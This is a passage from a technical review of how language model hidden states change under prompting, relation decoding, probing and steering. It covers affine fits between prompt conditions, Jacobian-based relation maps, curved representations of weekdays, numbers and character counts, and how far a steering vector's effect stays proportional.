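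The procedure scores each map only on what the simpler maps leave unexplained, so the affine map's second-place score measures its improvement over translation, rotation and axis scaling combined.

### Why translation can win on variance and leave the geometry unchanged

The best translation adds the average displacement, so on the data used to fit it

R² of translation = (squared length of the average displacement) / (average squared length of the displacements)

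The ratio is 1 if all displacements are equal and 0 if they cancel. On the weekday circle, it is 0 for "one day later" and one half for "make it Friday". A high ratio for a prompt change means the stimuli share much of their displacement. Some of this shared part may come from the new wording or answer format, which are the same for every stimulus.

However, adding the same b to two hidden states leaves their difference unchanged:

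(h₁ + b) − (h₂ + b) = h₁ − h₂

If the representations of stories cluster by topic under prompt A, they still cluster by topic after translation, even if prompt B asks about emotion. Cheng and Kriegeskorte measure this with two scores. The first compares the ranking of all pairwise distances with the ranking expected for the target task. For example, if the task concerns the number of people in an image, distances should be greater between images whose counts differ more. The second, the silhouette score, compares each stimulus's average distance to its own category with its distance to the nearest other category. Neither score changes under translation or under rotation with uniform scaling, which multiplies every distance by the same number.

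To regroup the stories by emotion, a map has to shrink differences between topics and stretch differences between emotions. Axis scaling can do this only along the coordinate axes of the hidden space. Any matrix is equivalent to a rotation, a scaling along the axes, and another rotation. The axis-scaled map lacks the second rotation and reuses the first from the previous fit without adjusting it. The affine map has neither restriction, and it is the first of the five that nearly recovers the geometry of the target task. The neural network recovers slightly more, but its gain over the affine map is smaller than the affine map's gain over axis scaling.

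When Cheng and Kriegeskorte insert the predicted states into the model, translation alone (adding a constant vector) can change behaviour substantially, and each richer map brings it closer to the behaviour under prompt B. In one LLaVA-OneVision example, prompt A is "Are there people in this image?" and prompt B is "How many people are in this image?" With the translated states, the model gives the same count as it does with the actual prompt-B state for four of seven example images. If prompt A asks for the capital of France instead, the model answers "two" for at least six of the seven images. The shared vector can make the model answer with a number, but it cannot carry a different count for each image.

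Rotation with uniform scaling gives the same count as the actual state for five of the seven images in the second case, although it scores no better than translation on either geometric measure. The later layers respond to particular directions in hidden space, so a rotation can change the output without changing any relative distance. A map can therefore be useful for steering even if it scores badly on distances. It could also score well but put information in directions the later layers ignore.

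### What the fits leave open

The network's small contribution is weak evidence against nonlinearity. Cheng and Kriegeskorte describe its share as a lower bound on what an arbitrary nonlinear map could explain, and the bound may be quite loose. The network's predictions pass through a single hidden layer of 512 units, while the affine map can use as many dimensions as the training data allow. The network therefore cannot reproduce every affine map, although the analysis treats the five classes as nested. Its increment combines the gain from nonlinearity with the loss from the narrow hidden layer.

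The held-out stimuli also closely resemble the training stimuli. There are 30 stories for each combination of emotion and topic, so nearly every test story shares its combination with about two dozen training stories. If the 64 combinations formed tight clusters in 4,096 dimensions, with centres in general position, some affine map would take those centres to any 64 targets, however irregular the true transformation was. That map would then make good predictions for new stories from the same clusters. Real hidden states also vary within each combination, so this can't fully explain the fit, but cross-validation within one dataset doesn't rule out that it contributes.

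Transfer to new material is a harder test, and the results are mixed. For Llama 3, Cheng and Kriegeskorte fit the maps to three rewordings of the emotion question and test them on the original wording. These maps do nearly as well as maps fitted to the original, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, they do nearly as well mainly in the deeper layers. When the maps are fitted on one dataset and applied to another, they still explain much of the variance they explained before, but the contribution of each map changes. From EmotionalStory to a dataset of writing styles, the contribution of translation drops markedly in the deeper layers. Transfer in the opposite direction works better. The fitted maps therefore capture something about the change of task, but also properties of the particular stimuli.

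These results cover populations of stimuli at one layer and one token, with single instructions and no worked examples in the prompt. The best type of map could differ in other settings. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) studies displacements from layer to layer in small 12-layer models. In the earlier layers, one rotation fitted to ordinary tokens carries a set of concept vectors to the next layer with an R² of 0.93. In the late layers that write the answer, the best rotation captures only 0.38 of the change, because the model mostly adds new content there.

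### A global fit and a first-order approximation

Cheng and Kriegeskorte conclude that an affine map approximates the effects of prompting well at the population level. This is not evidence for a tangent space, because a least-squares fit has no base point. Its slope is the one that minimizes average error over the data, and it may differ from the derivative at every point. A first-order approximation takes its slope from the derivative at a base point and becomes more accurate closer to that point.

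A one-dimensional example shows how much the best-fitting linear map can differ from the derivative. Let x be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let the true map be x³. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of 0.6 and explains 84% of the variance. The derivative at the centre is 0, so the first-order approximation there predicts no change. The average of the derivative over all x is 1. If we halve the range of x, the slope of the best-fitting line falls to 0.15. All four slopes belong to linear approximations of the same function, and a good fit by one does not show that the others are accurate.

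The displacements in these experiments are also large in the top layers, where their total squared size is between 10% and 100% of that of the hidden states. A typical displacement there is between about a third as long as a hidden state and fully as long. In early layers, the total squared size is only between 0.01% and 1% of that of the hidden states. A tangent reading requires displacements that are short relative to the reach, which Cheng and Kriegeskorte do not estimate. Their prompts also do not form a continuous family with a derivative at prompt A.

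A perfect affine fit would show that the map from A states to B states has the same Jacobian M everywhere. *LAG-XAI* assumes this when it uses a single operator for paraphrase. The assumption is much stronger than the existence of tangent spaces, each of which requires only a good approximation near its own base point. An imperfect fit does not establish a constant Jacobian or the existence of tangent spaces. Even a perfect fit would leave the curvature of the hidden states undetermined, because an affine map can take a circle to an ellipse exactly, although both are curved everywhere.

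A direct test would fit a separate map to each group of similar stimuli, then shrink the groups until each map converged to a local derivative. If the derivatives agreed across groups, the global map could also be interpreted as a derivative.

### Relation maps built from derivatives

An older line of work does start from derivatives. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, study how models complete statements such as "Miles Davis plays the", where the subject is Miles Davis and the answer is "trumpet". Let s be the hidden state at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and F(s) the final-layer state from which the model predicts the answer. With W as the Jacobian of F at a subject s₀, the first-order approximation is

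F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀)

This evidence is about how the later layers respond to a change in hidden state, while the prompt maps compare two hidden states at the same layer. It therefore tests how those layers use a representation, which is the second place where nonlinearity can enter.

Hernandez and colleagues compute W and the constant term at eight subjects, average them, and apply the resulting map to other subjects of the same relation. They test 47 relations, including a country's capital, the colour of a fruit and the past tense of a verb, mainly in the language model GPT-J. They measure faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the map and the full model have the same most likely next token. In 48% of the relations, the two agree for most subjects. For capitals, they agree for about 85% of subjects. A single translation estimated from examples and a linear regression trained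 on eight subjects both do worse.

The linear approximation fails for other relations. GPT-J correctly names the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods exceeds 6% faithfulness on this relation at any layer. The model evidently retrieves these names through a computation that a single linear map of the hidden state does not closely approximate.

The maps that fit well also needed a correction, because the averaged Jacobian W underestimates how much the output changes between subjects. Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiply W by a constant β, which they set to 2.25 for GPT-J. The correction raises mean faithfulness over all relations from 0.43 to 0.59. They attribute the underestimate to layer normalisation, which removes changes in scale, so a Jacobian can give the right direction of change but the wrong magnitude.

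They measure the underestimation by integrating the actual Jacobian along the straight line from one subject's hidden state to another's, which gives the true change in output. For four relations, the true change is on average 2.5 to 4.3 times what the averaged Jacobian predicts. If F were affine, the ratio would be 1. The correction therefore measures a nonlinearity in F, the difference between the derivative at the subjects and the average slope between them.

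A saturating function can change more between two points than its slope at either point predicts. For example, tanh(x) is steep in the middle and flattens out at both ends. Its slope is 0.18 at x = −1.5 and x = 1.5, but the chord between these points has a slope of 0.60, 3.3 times as steep. Hidden states that produce a confident answer may lie in similarly flat regions, with most of the change happening between them, although the measured ratios alone do not prove this.

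Reversing the map gives a way to edit the model. To replace an answer o by another answer o′, Hernandez and colleagues add

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

to the subject's hidden state, with an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions of W. With the best settings for each relation, this makes the new answer the most likely one in 81% of cases on average. If the corrected map were an exact description, the edit should be shorter by the factor β. They found that the longer edit worked better, another sign that the direction from the derivative is more reliable than its length.

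Later work has tried to explain why some relations fit and others do not. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, find the same spread in a newer model, OLMo-3 7B, with 87.5% faithfulness for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. They write the corrected prediction for a subject s as

the average over reference subjects sᵢ of [F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)]

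where Jᵢ is the Jacobian at sᵢ. The first term is the same for every s. At β = 1, which is the true first-order approximation, this shared term dominates and the map returns much the same answer for every subject. A larger β amplifies the part that differs between subjects.

Their main result is that one can partly predict faithfulness without using the relation. They compute Jacobians under the neutral prompt "{} is known for", where {} is the subject's name, and check how highly the resulting readout ranks the model's answer to the actual question. This score has a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness across 28 relations. They infer that linear decodability depends largely on what the subject's hidden state already contains, and less on the relation. For capitals, a country's hidden state may already make the answer prominent, so the later layers have little to compute. The estimate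 is somewhat optimistic because they choose the layer and β for each relation on the same subjects they score.

Rohweder and colleagues also show that faithfulness is a lenient measure. When the relation is a person's university, the model's answer begins with the token "University" for 54 of 91 subjects, so a map can score well without identifying any university. Faithfulness is higher than the neutral readout predicts for relations with few possible answers, such as the gender of a name, and lower for relations with hundreds, such as fathers and mothers. A map can therefore match the model's most likely token while making large errors in the predicted hidden state, and a success rate of 87.5% is not comparable with an R² of 0.875.

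*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that in GPT-J and Llama 7B, multiplying by the averaged Jacobian, without adding the constant term, models changes of word form almost as well as the full affine map. A simple translation would describe these relations poorly, since nearly all of the map's accuracy comes from the matrix term, which varies with the subject.

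### When a curved orbit has an exact linear action

On the weekday circle, one rotation matrix moves every day forward, even though the displacements all point in different directions. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) gives a general condition for such a matrix to exist. The experiments use colour changes in image encoders, but the condition is a result in linear algebra, so it applies to any hidden space.

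When the hue of an object runs once around the colour wheel, its hidden state traces a closed curve, or orbit. Like any smooth periodic curve, the orbit is a sum of harmonics. The first harmonic consists of cos θ and sin θ, the second of cos 2θ and sin 2θ, and so on. Put these functions into a vector c(θ), and let the matrix B turn them into a hidden state, z = Bc. Turning the hue by an angle Δ rotates the first pair by Δ, the second by 2Δ and the k-th by kΔ. Call this block of rotations A. A matrix K that performs the same change on the hidden states must satisfy

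KB = BA

Such a K exists exactly when every combination of harmonics c that B sends to zero is still sent to zero by B after the rotation A. The condition is necessary because if Bc = 0, then BAc = KBc = 0.

Suppose a representation keeps cos θ, sin θ and cos 2θ but drops sin 2θ. After a 45° turn, the third coordinate should be cos(2θ + 90°) = −sin 2θ. Over the full circle, this is uncorrelated with all three original coordinates, so a linear map cannot predict any of it. The original coordinates still determine it, because sin 2θ = 2 sin θ cos θ, but computing it requires multiplying two of them. Adding sin 2θ as a fourth coordinate makes an exact linear map possible. More generally, a simple way to allow an exact linear map is to keep both the sine and cosine of each harmonic in a limited band.

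The resulting curve can bend in four dimensions, yet for each angle a single matrix still moves all its points exactly. The matrix works for a step of any size, whereas a tangent line approximates only a short one. But a good fit to only seven points, such as the weekdays, is weak evidence of a simple layout, because an affine map can fit so few points almost wherever they lie.

Sun measures the harmonics for hue in trained image encoders. The first two account for 84 to 88% of the orbit's squared deviation from its centre, and their planes are almost the same for objects of different shapes. In a comparison at five places in the networks, the best global family of maps did worse than leaving the features unchanged, even though these measurements seem to favour one shared linear action. Maps fitted to 40° segments of the colour wheel did better than that baseline.

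The hidden space has far more dimensions than the few harmonics require, so B can keep them all separate and the condition holds automatically. Sun instead attributes the failure to the content of the images. The rotation planes are shared, but the size of each harmonic depends on the object's shape, so a matrix that fits one orbit may not fit another. Untrained versions of the same networks show the strong low harmonics at least as clearly, so learning is not their main cause.

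On real photographs, a single linear map in the early layers still reproduces part of the effect of a hue change. Sun scores the map by its effect on the network's output, where 1 is a perfect match to the output for the recoloured image and 0 is no improvement over leaving the features alone. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the score falls from 0.60 at the earliest of four depths to 0.10 at the last.

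## What do linear probes show about the shape of a representation?

A linear probe predicts a single number, w·h + b, whereas the maps that researchers fit to prompts, relations and hues predict an entire hidden state. A successful probe therefore shows only that a weighted sum of the coordinates of h tracks the property. Suppose the property is a quantity z, such as a year, and the probe is exact. Any displacement D that raises z by one must then satisfy w·D = 1. In a 4,096-dimensional space, this fixes the component of D along w and leaves the other 4,095 free, so two displacements can satisfy it and still point in almost opposite directions.

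A linear probe with a high but imperfect R² constrains the shape of a representation even less than a perfect one does. If hidden states are evenly spaced along a semicircle, the best linear probe for position along the arc uses the coordinate along the diameter and has an R² of 96/π⁴, or about 0.986. Yet the tangent turns by 180° between the two ends, so a small step forward at the start points in the opposite direction from a small step forward at the end. The R² is still 0.90 for three quarters of a circle, and it falls to 0.61 only for a full circle, where the last position meets the first.

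Linear classifiers can succeed where linear regression fits imperfectly. On the weekday circle, the best linear probe for the number of the day (0 to 6) has an R² of 0.66, but seven separate linear classifiers, one per day, can all be perfectly accurate. This is because the days are the corners of a regular heptagon, and a straight line can separate any corner from the other six.

### Weights and displacements under a change of coordinates

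Rescaling a single coordinate already changes a probe's weights and a displacement in opposite ways. Yao and colleagues give the general rule. Describe the hidden space in new coordinates, h′ = Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix. The shift t cancels from any difference, so a displacement v becomes

v′ = Av

For the probe to give the same output as before, its weights and constant must become

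w′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w and b′ = b − w′·t

The product w·v, which is the change in the probe's output when v is added, is the same in both descriptions, but the angle between w and v generally changes. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for turning weights into displacements is consistent under every invertible A, apart from the trivial one that sends all weights to zero. If A can only rotate or reflect the space, the weights can also serve as a displacement. If A can also rescale the whole space, only their direction can be used, because doubling every hidden state doubles v and halves w. The cosine between a probe and a steering vector is therefore meaningful only if angles in hidden space are meaningful, and adding the weights to a hidden state also requires a fixed scale. Inference-Time Intervention, an early steering method, accounts for scale by normalising its direction and multiplying it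 by the standard deviation of the hidden states along it.

The size of the discrepancy depends on how the hidden states spread. Suppose that two classes have normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, and that their means differ by δ. The quadratic terms of the two densities cancel, which leaves

log [p₁(h)/p₀(h)] = (Σ⁻¹δ)·h + constant

The best probe therefore has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, while the difference-of-means steering vector is δ. Take Σ = diag(9, 1) and δ = (3, 1). The first coordinate has the larger difference but is also noisier, so the weights are proportional to (1/3, 1). The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is

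(3 × 1/3 + 1 × 1)/(√10 × √(10/9)) = 0.6

and the angle is 53°. With classes of equal size, the probe classifies 76% of cases correctly, compared with 71% for a classifier that uses δ as its weights. For steering, the order reverses. To change the probe's output as much as δ does, one has to add (0.6, 1.8) in the direction of the weights. Starting from one class mean, this step ends 2.5 away from the other, although the means were only 3.2 apart. The probe gives the same output at both endpoints and cannot detect the miss.

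Dividing the first coordinate by 3 turns both vectors into (1, 1) and reduces the angle between them to zero, but the classes remain just as easy to separate. Because rescaling can change angles in this way, Park and colleagues choose a measure of angles in which concepts that can vary separately are perpendicular. Yao and colleagues cite the objection that nearly perpendicular directions are common in high-dimensional spaces, and that rescaling by the covariance can produce them regardless of what the model has learned.

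Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, fits the two kinds of vector by separate regressions. One predicts a feature of a concept from the hidden state and gives the weights w. The other predicts the hidden state from the feature and gives the direction u that encodes it. If the rows of X are n hidden states minus their average, and f lists the feature's values, the solutions are

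w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀf and u = Xᵀf/n

where λ sets how strongly the first regression penalises large weights. With no penalty, w is the inverse covariance times u, as in the Gaussian case. A very large penalty makes w parallel to u. The angle between a trained probe and a steering vector therefore depends partly on a training setting.

In some parts of a transformer, the angles between vectors can differ even between models that compute the same function. An attention head compares queries with keys by their dot products, so multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and every key by that matrix's inverse transpose leaves the model's output unchanged. But it can change the cosines between queries. This transformation does not affect the residual stream, where researchers usually probe and steer.

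### Why a network might bend a simple quantity

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a reason why even a one-dimensional quantity z might follow a curved path. Much of what a layer does to a hidden state begins with weighted sums, so the way the hidden states are arranged determines which functions of z the layer can compute there. If the states lie on a straight line and are linear in z, weighted sums can produce only functions of the form az + b. If the states are (z, z², z³), weighted sums plus a constant can produce any cubic polynomial in z. A linear probe can then read any of these polynomials exactly, including z itself, which is still one of the coordinates, even though the states trace a curve through three dimensions.

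A family of probes for different functions of z can distinguish these layouts, though a single probe for z cannot. Modell's method searches for the functions that hidden states predict best. Modell applied it to layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, half of them for training. The most predictable function is close to the year itself. After a rotation that makes them easier to interpret, others roughly separate the decades, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on held-out works. If the years lay on a straight line, no weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates could peak in the middle of the period, so even these modest scores are evidence of a bend.

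Modell and colleagues also prove that length along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept if, for nearby values, cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function of the squared distance in the concept. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in nearly perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years are too far apart for length along the curve to be proportional to time. Measuring time by the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, raises the correlation between the two distances to 0.99. Modell and colleagues introduced this scale after the ordinary one had failed, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

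### Weekdays, numbers and character counts

Engels and colleagues found their circles of weekdays and months without training a probe for either. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time, and looked at the principal components of the rebuilt states. In GPT-2 small, the weekday circle lies in the plane of the second and third components. They also tested whether such a plane splits into two independent features, or into features that never occur together, and the weekday group scored as harder to split than typical groups.

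The plane captures only part of the layout. Modell and colleagues plotted the Mistral 7B weekdays and months in three dimensions, and both loops rise and fall along the third. Linear classifiers can still separate each day from the others, because points that are linearly separable in two dimensions stay separable when a third is added.

Engels and colleagues' interventions suggest that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, but a model that represents the twelve months as a circle doesn't necessarily use that circle to add. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier evidence that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is four months after June?" by ordinary base-ten addition. The relevant circles have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and Todd and colleagues find them with pairs of linear probes, one trained to predict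 the cosine and the other the sine. Fine-tuning the model to sharpen these circles, without training it on the answers, raises its accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%.

Copying the sharpened coordinates from those planes into the original model raises accuracy only to 37.3%, whereas copying the 16 directions in which the two models' hidden states differ most recovers most of the gain. Todd and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning has useful effects outside the planes it targets. Part of the explanation may be that planes defined by probe weights need not contain the directions in which the states move.

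Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, predict the hidden state from the number, the reverse of what a probe does. They model the hidden state for a whole number a from 0 to 99 as a matrix C times a list of nine functions: a itself, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this layout a generalised helix because one linear term and one circle would make a helix. The sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number, so the modelled states span at most eight dimensions. If C maps the eight nonzero functions to linearly independent directions, a linear probe can recover a from the linear term and whether a is even from the cosine with period 2.

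The fit also describes the displacements. Adding 10 returns the state to the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the linear term and the position on the circle with period 100 change. Adding 1 moves the state around every circle. The evenness component changes sign from one number to the next, so its changes would cancel out in an average "plus one" vector. How constant a displacement is can therefore depend on the size of the step, even within one layout.

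Kantamneni and Tegmark test whether GPT-J, one of three models they study, uses the helix. They run the model on one addition problem and insert the helix's fitted state for a number from another problem. At the best layer, this raises the logit of the other problem's answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the actual hidden state and 6.13 for its first nine principal components. The circles without the linear term still raise it by 6.83, so the component that a probe for size would read contributes little to addition. On multiplication by 1.5, the helix does worse than the principal components (5.16 against 6.65), which suggests that the hidden states contain structure the fit misses. The first principal component also jumps at 100, where numbers gain a third digit, so a smooth curve through the two-digit numbers does not simply continue beyond them.

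Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, provides the clearest contrast between a probe's score and the shape of a representation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how the model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires counting the characters since the last break. A linear probe after layer 1 predicts this count with an R² of 0.985, about what it would score if the counts lay along a semicircle. If the counts were evenly spread from 1 to 150, this score would correspond to a typical error of about 5 characters, enough to affect whether a short word seems to fit.

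Gurnee and colleagues average the layer 2 hidden states for each of the 150 counts and find that these averages lie on a twisting curve rather than a line, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. They also train a classifier with one output per count. Each output peaks at its own count, falls off on both sides, and then rises slightly again at more distant counts. They reproduce this "ringing" by starting with a circle of vectors in 150 dimensions, each similar only to its neighbours, and projecting it onto five. The projection cannot keep all the distant vectors perpendicular, so some end up pointing partly the same way. A successful linear probe for the count needs only one direction in the six dimensions along which the ripples roughly cancel and the overall trend with count remains.

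Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the extra dimensions. The first is that fitting 150 distinguishable counts on a straight line would require either very long vectors or very small gaps, and normalisation would remove much of the difference in length. The second is that a curve can be rotated. One attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which gives a strong match just before the line of text is full. If the two numbers were represented on a straight line, their product would keep growing instead of peaking at the right place.

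Todd and colleagues find a similar curve in the open model Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 5, three dimensions account for 96.8% of the variance of the average states. Removing them sharply increases errors in line breaking, while removing three random dimensions has almost no effect. A linear probe reaches an R² of 0.86. An ideal helix accounts for 69% of the variance of individual hidden states in the three probed dimensions. Fine-tuning on the helix raises this share to 93% and cuts the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary fine-tuning on line breaks raises the share only to 73% but cuts the error to 4.6 characters, so a closer fit to the helix does not by itself mean better counting.

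Some of these findings depend on how lengths and angles are measured. Yao and colleagues list the exact dimension of a subspace among the quantities that a change of coordinates preserves, but not shares of variance or cosines. An invertible affine map can change the 95% share of variance for character counts, but it cannot straighten a bent curve, because its inverse is also affine and affine maps keep straight lines straight.

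### When steering works and a linear read-out fails

If probes and steering vectors measure different things, one may succeed where the other fails. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) looked for such cases with function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. Each vector is the average hidden state after 15 correct examples of a task minus the average after 15 incorrect ones. Nadaf used 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or forming a past tense, and tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each task had eight prompt templates, and the study tested 4,032 transfers of a vector from one template to another.

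The read-out is the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer. Nadaf counts it as successful if, at some layer, the correct token is among the ten highest-scoring for more than 10% of the examples, and counts steering as successful if more than 10% of the resulting answers are correct.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
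|---|---|---|
| Logit lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

Each of the 72 cases pairs a task with a model. Nadaf had expected to find answers that the lens could decode but steering could not produce, but he more often found answers that steering could produce and the lens could not decode. The base version of Llama named capitals with 88% accuracy under steering at layer 4 (66.5% averaged over templates), while the lens's accuracy never exceeded 5.6%. Steering worked best in early layers, and the lens decoded answers only in layers near the end of the model. Even vectors with over 90% accuracy produced incoherent lists of tokens when Nadaf passed them through the output matrix. He infers that they encode an instruction to compute something rather than the answer itself.

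This is good evidence that a steering vector need not point towards the tokens it eventually makes likely. It is much weaker evidence against linear decodability, because the logit lens uses fixed weights rather than a trained probe. Nadaf chose it to avoid the objection that a trained probe might find information the model does not use. He acknowledges that early hidden states may not yet be in a form the output matrix can decode. A different matrix might succeed, as Hernandez and colleagues' linear map did for most capitals in GPT-J.

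The lens is also used to find the answer, while the vector represents the task. If the average hidden states after correct and incorrect examples differ, projecting the hidden states onto the difference between those averages gives a different mean for each group. A linear probe can therefore detect some task information along a difference-of-means vector, although the groups may overlap too much for accurate classification.

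Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Steering counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in a short continuation, usually of five tokens, whereas the lens counts as correct only if it predicts the answer's first token as the next token. For capitals in the base Llama model, the lens's maximum score is below 8% even when Nadaf applies it to the steered hidden states. At the last layer, the lens reproduces the model's own prediction, so if this maximum includes the last layer, most of the correct answers must start later in the continuation or with a token that the lens's scoring does not count. In Mistral, however, steering can make the answer readable with the lens. For the colours of objects, the lens's score rises from 1% to 92% with one template.

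Modell's experiment with release years shows the reverse pattern. He adds the vector for a chosen year at the last token of a work's title and measures how often Llama 2 7B completes the prompt with a year within two of the target. The effect peaks at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, drops sharply after layer 15 and disappears by layer 20. The year can still be read from the title's hidden state about as well in those later layers as in the middle ones. Attention has probably copied the year to later tokens by then, so changing it at the title no longer affects the answer.

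## How far can a steering vector be scaled before the model's response stops being proportional?

Nearly every smooth response to a steering vector looks proportional over a short enough step, and a Taylor expansion shows what ends this range.

Let y be a number that the model computes from the hidden state h, such as a logit or the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token). Replacing h by h + αv changes y to

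y(α) = y(0) + gα + cα²/2 + tα³/6 + …

where g, c and t are the first, second and third derivatives of y along v at α = 0. A proportional response consists of gα alone. The quadratic term has the same sign for α and −α, so it makes adding the vector and subtracting it differ in the size of their effects. The cubic term changes sign with α, so it strengthens or weakens both effects equally.

### Normalisation, attention and gates

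Normalisation is the easiest source of higher terms to work out. In its simplest form, it divides the hidden state by its length. Take a hidden state of length 1 and add α times a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The sum has length √(1 + α²), so after normalisation the component along the added vector is

α/√(1 + α²) = α − α³/2 + 3α⁵/8 − …

The component along the steering vector has slope 1 at α = 0, so its linear approximation is α. This approximation is 41% too high at α = 1 and 3.2 times the actual value at α = 3. The component along the original state falls from 1 at α = 0 to 0.71 at α = 1 and 0.32 at α = 3. If the two vectors are not at right angles, the response also has a quadratic term in α.

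Adding more terms of the series does not make the approximation better at large strengths. At α = 3, the true value is 0.95, but the linear and cubic terms together give −10.5. The series converges only up to α = 1 because the function has singularities at α = ±i, where 1 + α² is zero. *Ghosts of Softmax* (2026) applies the same reasoning to training, where the nearest complex singularity of the loss limits how far a Taylor expansion can predict the effect of changing the model's weights.

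Attention can produce the opposite error. An attention head computes each token's weight by applying softmax to a list of scores. Suppose a token has a weight of 1%, and steering raises its score in proportion to α while the other scores stay the same. When the score has risen by 4.6, the weight is 50%, but extrapolating from the initial slope gives only 5.5%.

In gated layers, a linear forecast can get even the sign of the change wrong. Swish, x·sigmoid(x), is a common activation function in current models. It is close to zero for very negative x and close to x for large positive x. At x = −4, its slope is −0.053. If steering raises x from −4 to 2, the linear forecast is a drop of 0.32, but the function rises by 1.83. Gated layers also multiply two numbers that both depend on the hidden state, and if each changes linearly with α, their product contains a term in α².

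All of this is consistent with every layer adding its output to the residual stream. Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that additive updates do not make a network linear in any useful sense. A hidden state can be written as the sum of all earlier outputs, each with weight 1, but the state of a network without residual connections can also be written as a weighted sum, with weight 1 on the latest output and 0 on the others. If such a sum were enough for linearity, every layered network would be linear. Hewitt attributes most of the nonlinear change after a vector is added to the MLPs and normalisation, and recommends judging steering methods by their results instead of justifying them by the architecture.

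### The trust radius

The expansion also gives an estimate of how far the linear forecast holds. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, sets a tolerance e and asks at what strength the quadratic and cubic terms together reach e times the linear term. Taking g, c and t as absolute values and dividing by α gives

(t/6)α² + (c/2)α = e g

The positive solution is

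α = (3/t) [√(c²/4 + 2teg/3) − c/2]

This is the trust radius, named after the "trust regions" of numerical optimisation. With g = 2, c = 4, t = 6 and e = 0.5, the equation becomes α² + 2α = 1, and the radius is √2 − 1, or 0.41. At that strength, the linear term is 0.83, and the quadratic and cubic terms add up to half of it.

A steeper slope makes the radius larger, and stronger curvature makes it smaller. If the slope is zero, the radius is zero, however gently the response curves. Doubling the length of v halves the radius.

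The formula is conservative in one respect, because it uses absolute values and so does not let the quadratic and cubic terms cancel. But it ignores all terms beyond the cubic, which can increase or decrease the error. In the normalisation example, the radius for e = 0.5 is exactly 1, and the true response there is 29% below the linear forecast, well within the tolerance. In the attention example, the radius corresponds to a rise in score of 0.81, and the true change there is 52% above the forecast, slightly over the tolerance.

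Some measures of the output have no linear term. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's predictions with steering differ from those without it. It is zero without steering and can't be negative, so its expansion starts with a quadratic term. That term defines the pullback metric, which measures the length of a small step in hidden space by how much it changes the output. *FishBack* (2026) derives a radius within which this quadratic approximation stays accurate. If the quadratic term for a step δ is at least m|δ|²/2 and the error is at most C|δ|³, then the error is at most a fraction η of the quadratic term as long as |δ| is at most ηm/(2C).

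### A test on eight models

The LessWrong post tested the trust radius on eight language models with 120 inputs each. Six are transformers (three sizes of Qwen 2.5, two of Pythia, and Gemma 2 2B), and two are Mamba models, which have a different architecture. The directions came from seven methods, with random directions as a baseline. For each direction and input, the post compared the radius from the formula with a measured one, the largest strength at which the model's response still passed a linearity test.

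At a strength of 1, which the post treats as the usual choice in steering papers, the response usually failed this test. The post groups the results into 43 cells, each a combination of model, layer and method. The median failure rate across these cells was 92% of inputs, with a range of 52 to 100%. A wider count covering all eight models gives a median of 89.2% and a range of 38.8 to 100%.

These percentages depend on the length of the vectors. A strength of 1 means adding the vector once, so halving the length of every vector would double every radius. The result is therefore evidence more about common practice than about hidden space itself. It comes from a forum post that has not been peer-reviewed, although its author has published the code.

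The predicted and measured radii correlate in all eight models, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.80. The formula explains about a quarter to two thirds of the variance in the examples with a measurable radius. In Gemma, using all three derivatives predicts the measured radius better than using the slope alone. Pythia and Mamba do not show this gain, which the author attributes to having too few samples. Outside Gemma, the slope may account for most of the correlation, so these results do not establish that strong curvature ends the linear range.

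The post also tests attribution patching, which relies on the same linear approximation. Activation patching replaces a hidden state h with another hidden state h′ and runs the rest of the model, which takes a lot of computation to repeat for every layer and token. Attribution patching instead estimates the change in output by multiplying the gradient of the output at h by h′ − h, so one gradient calculation can cover many replacements. Across three model families, this estimate captured only 23 to 47% of the true effect.

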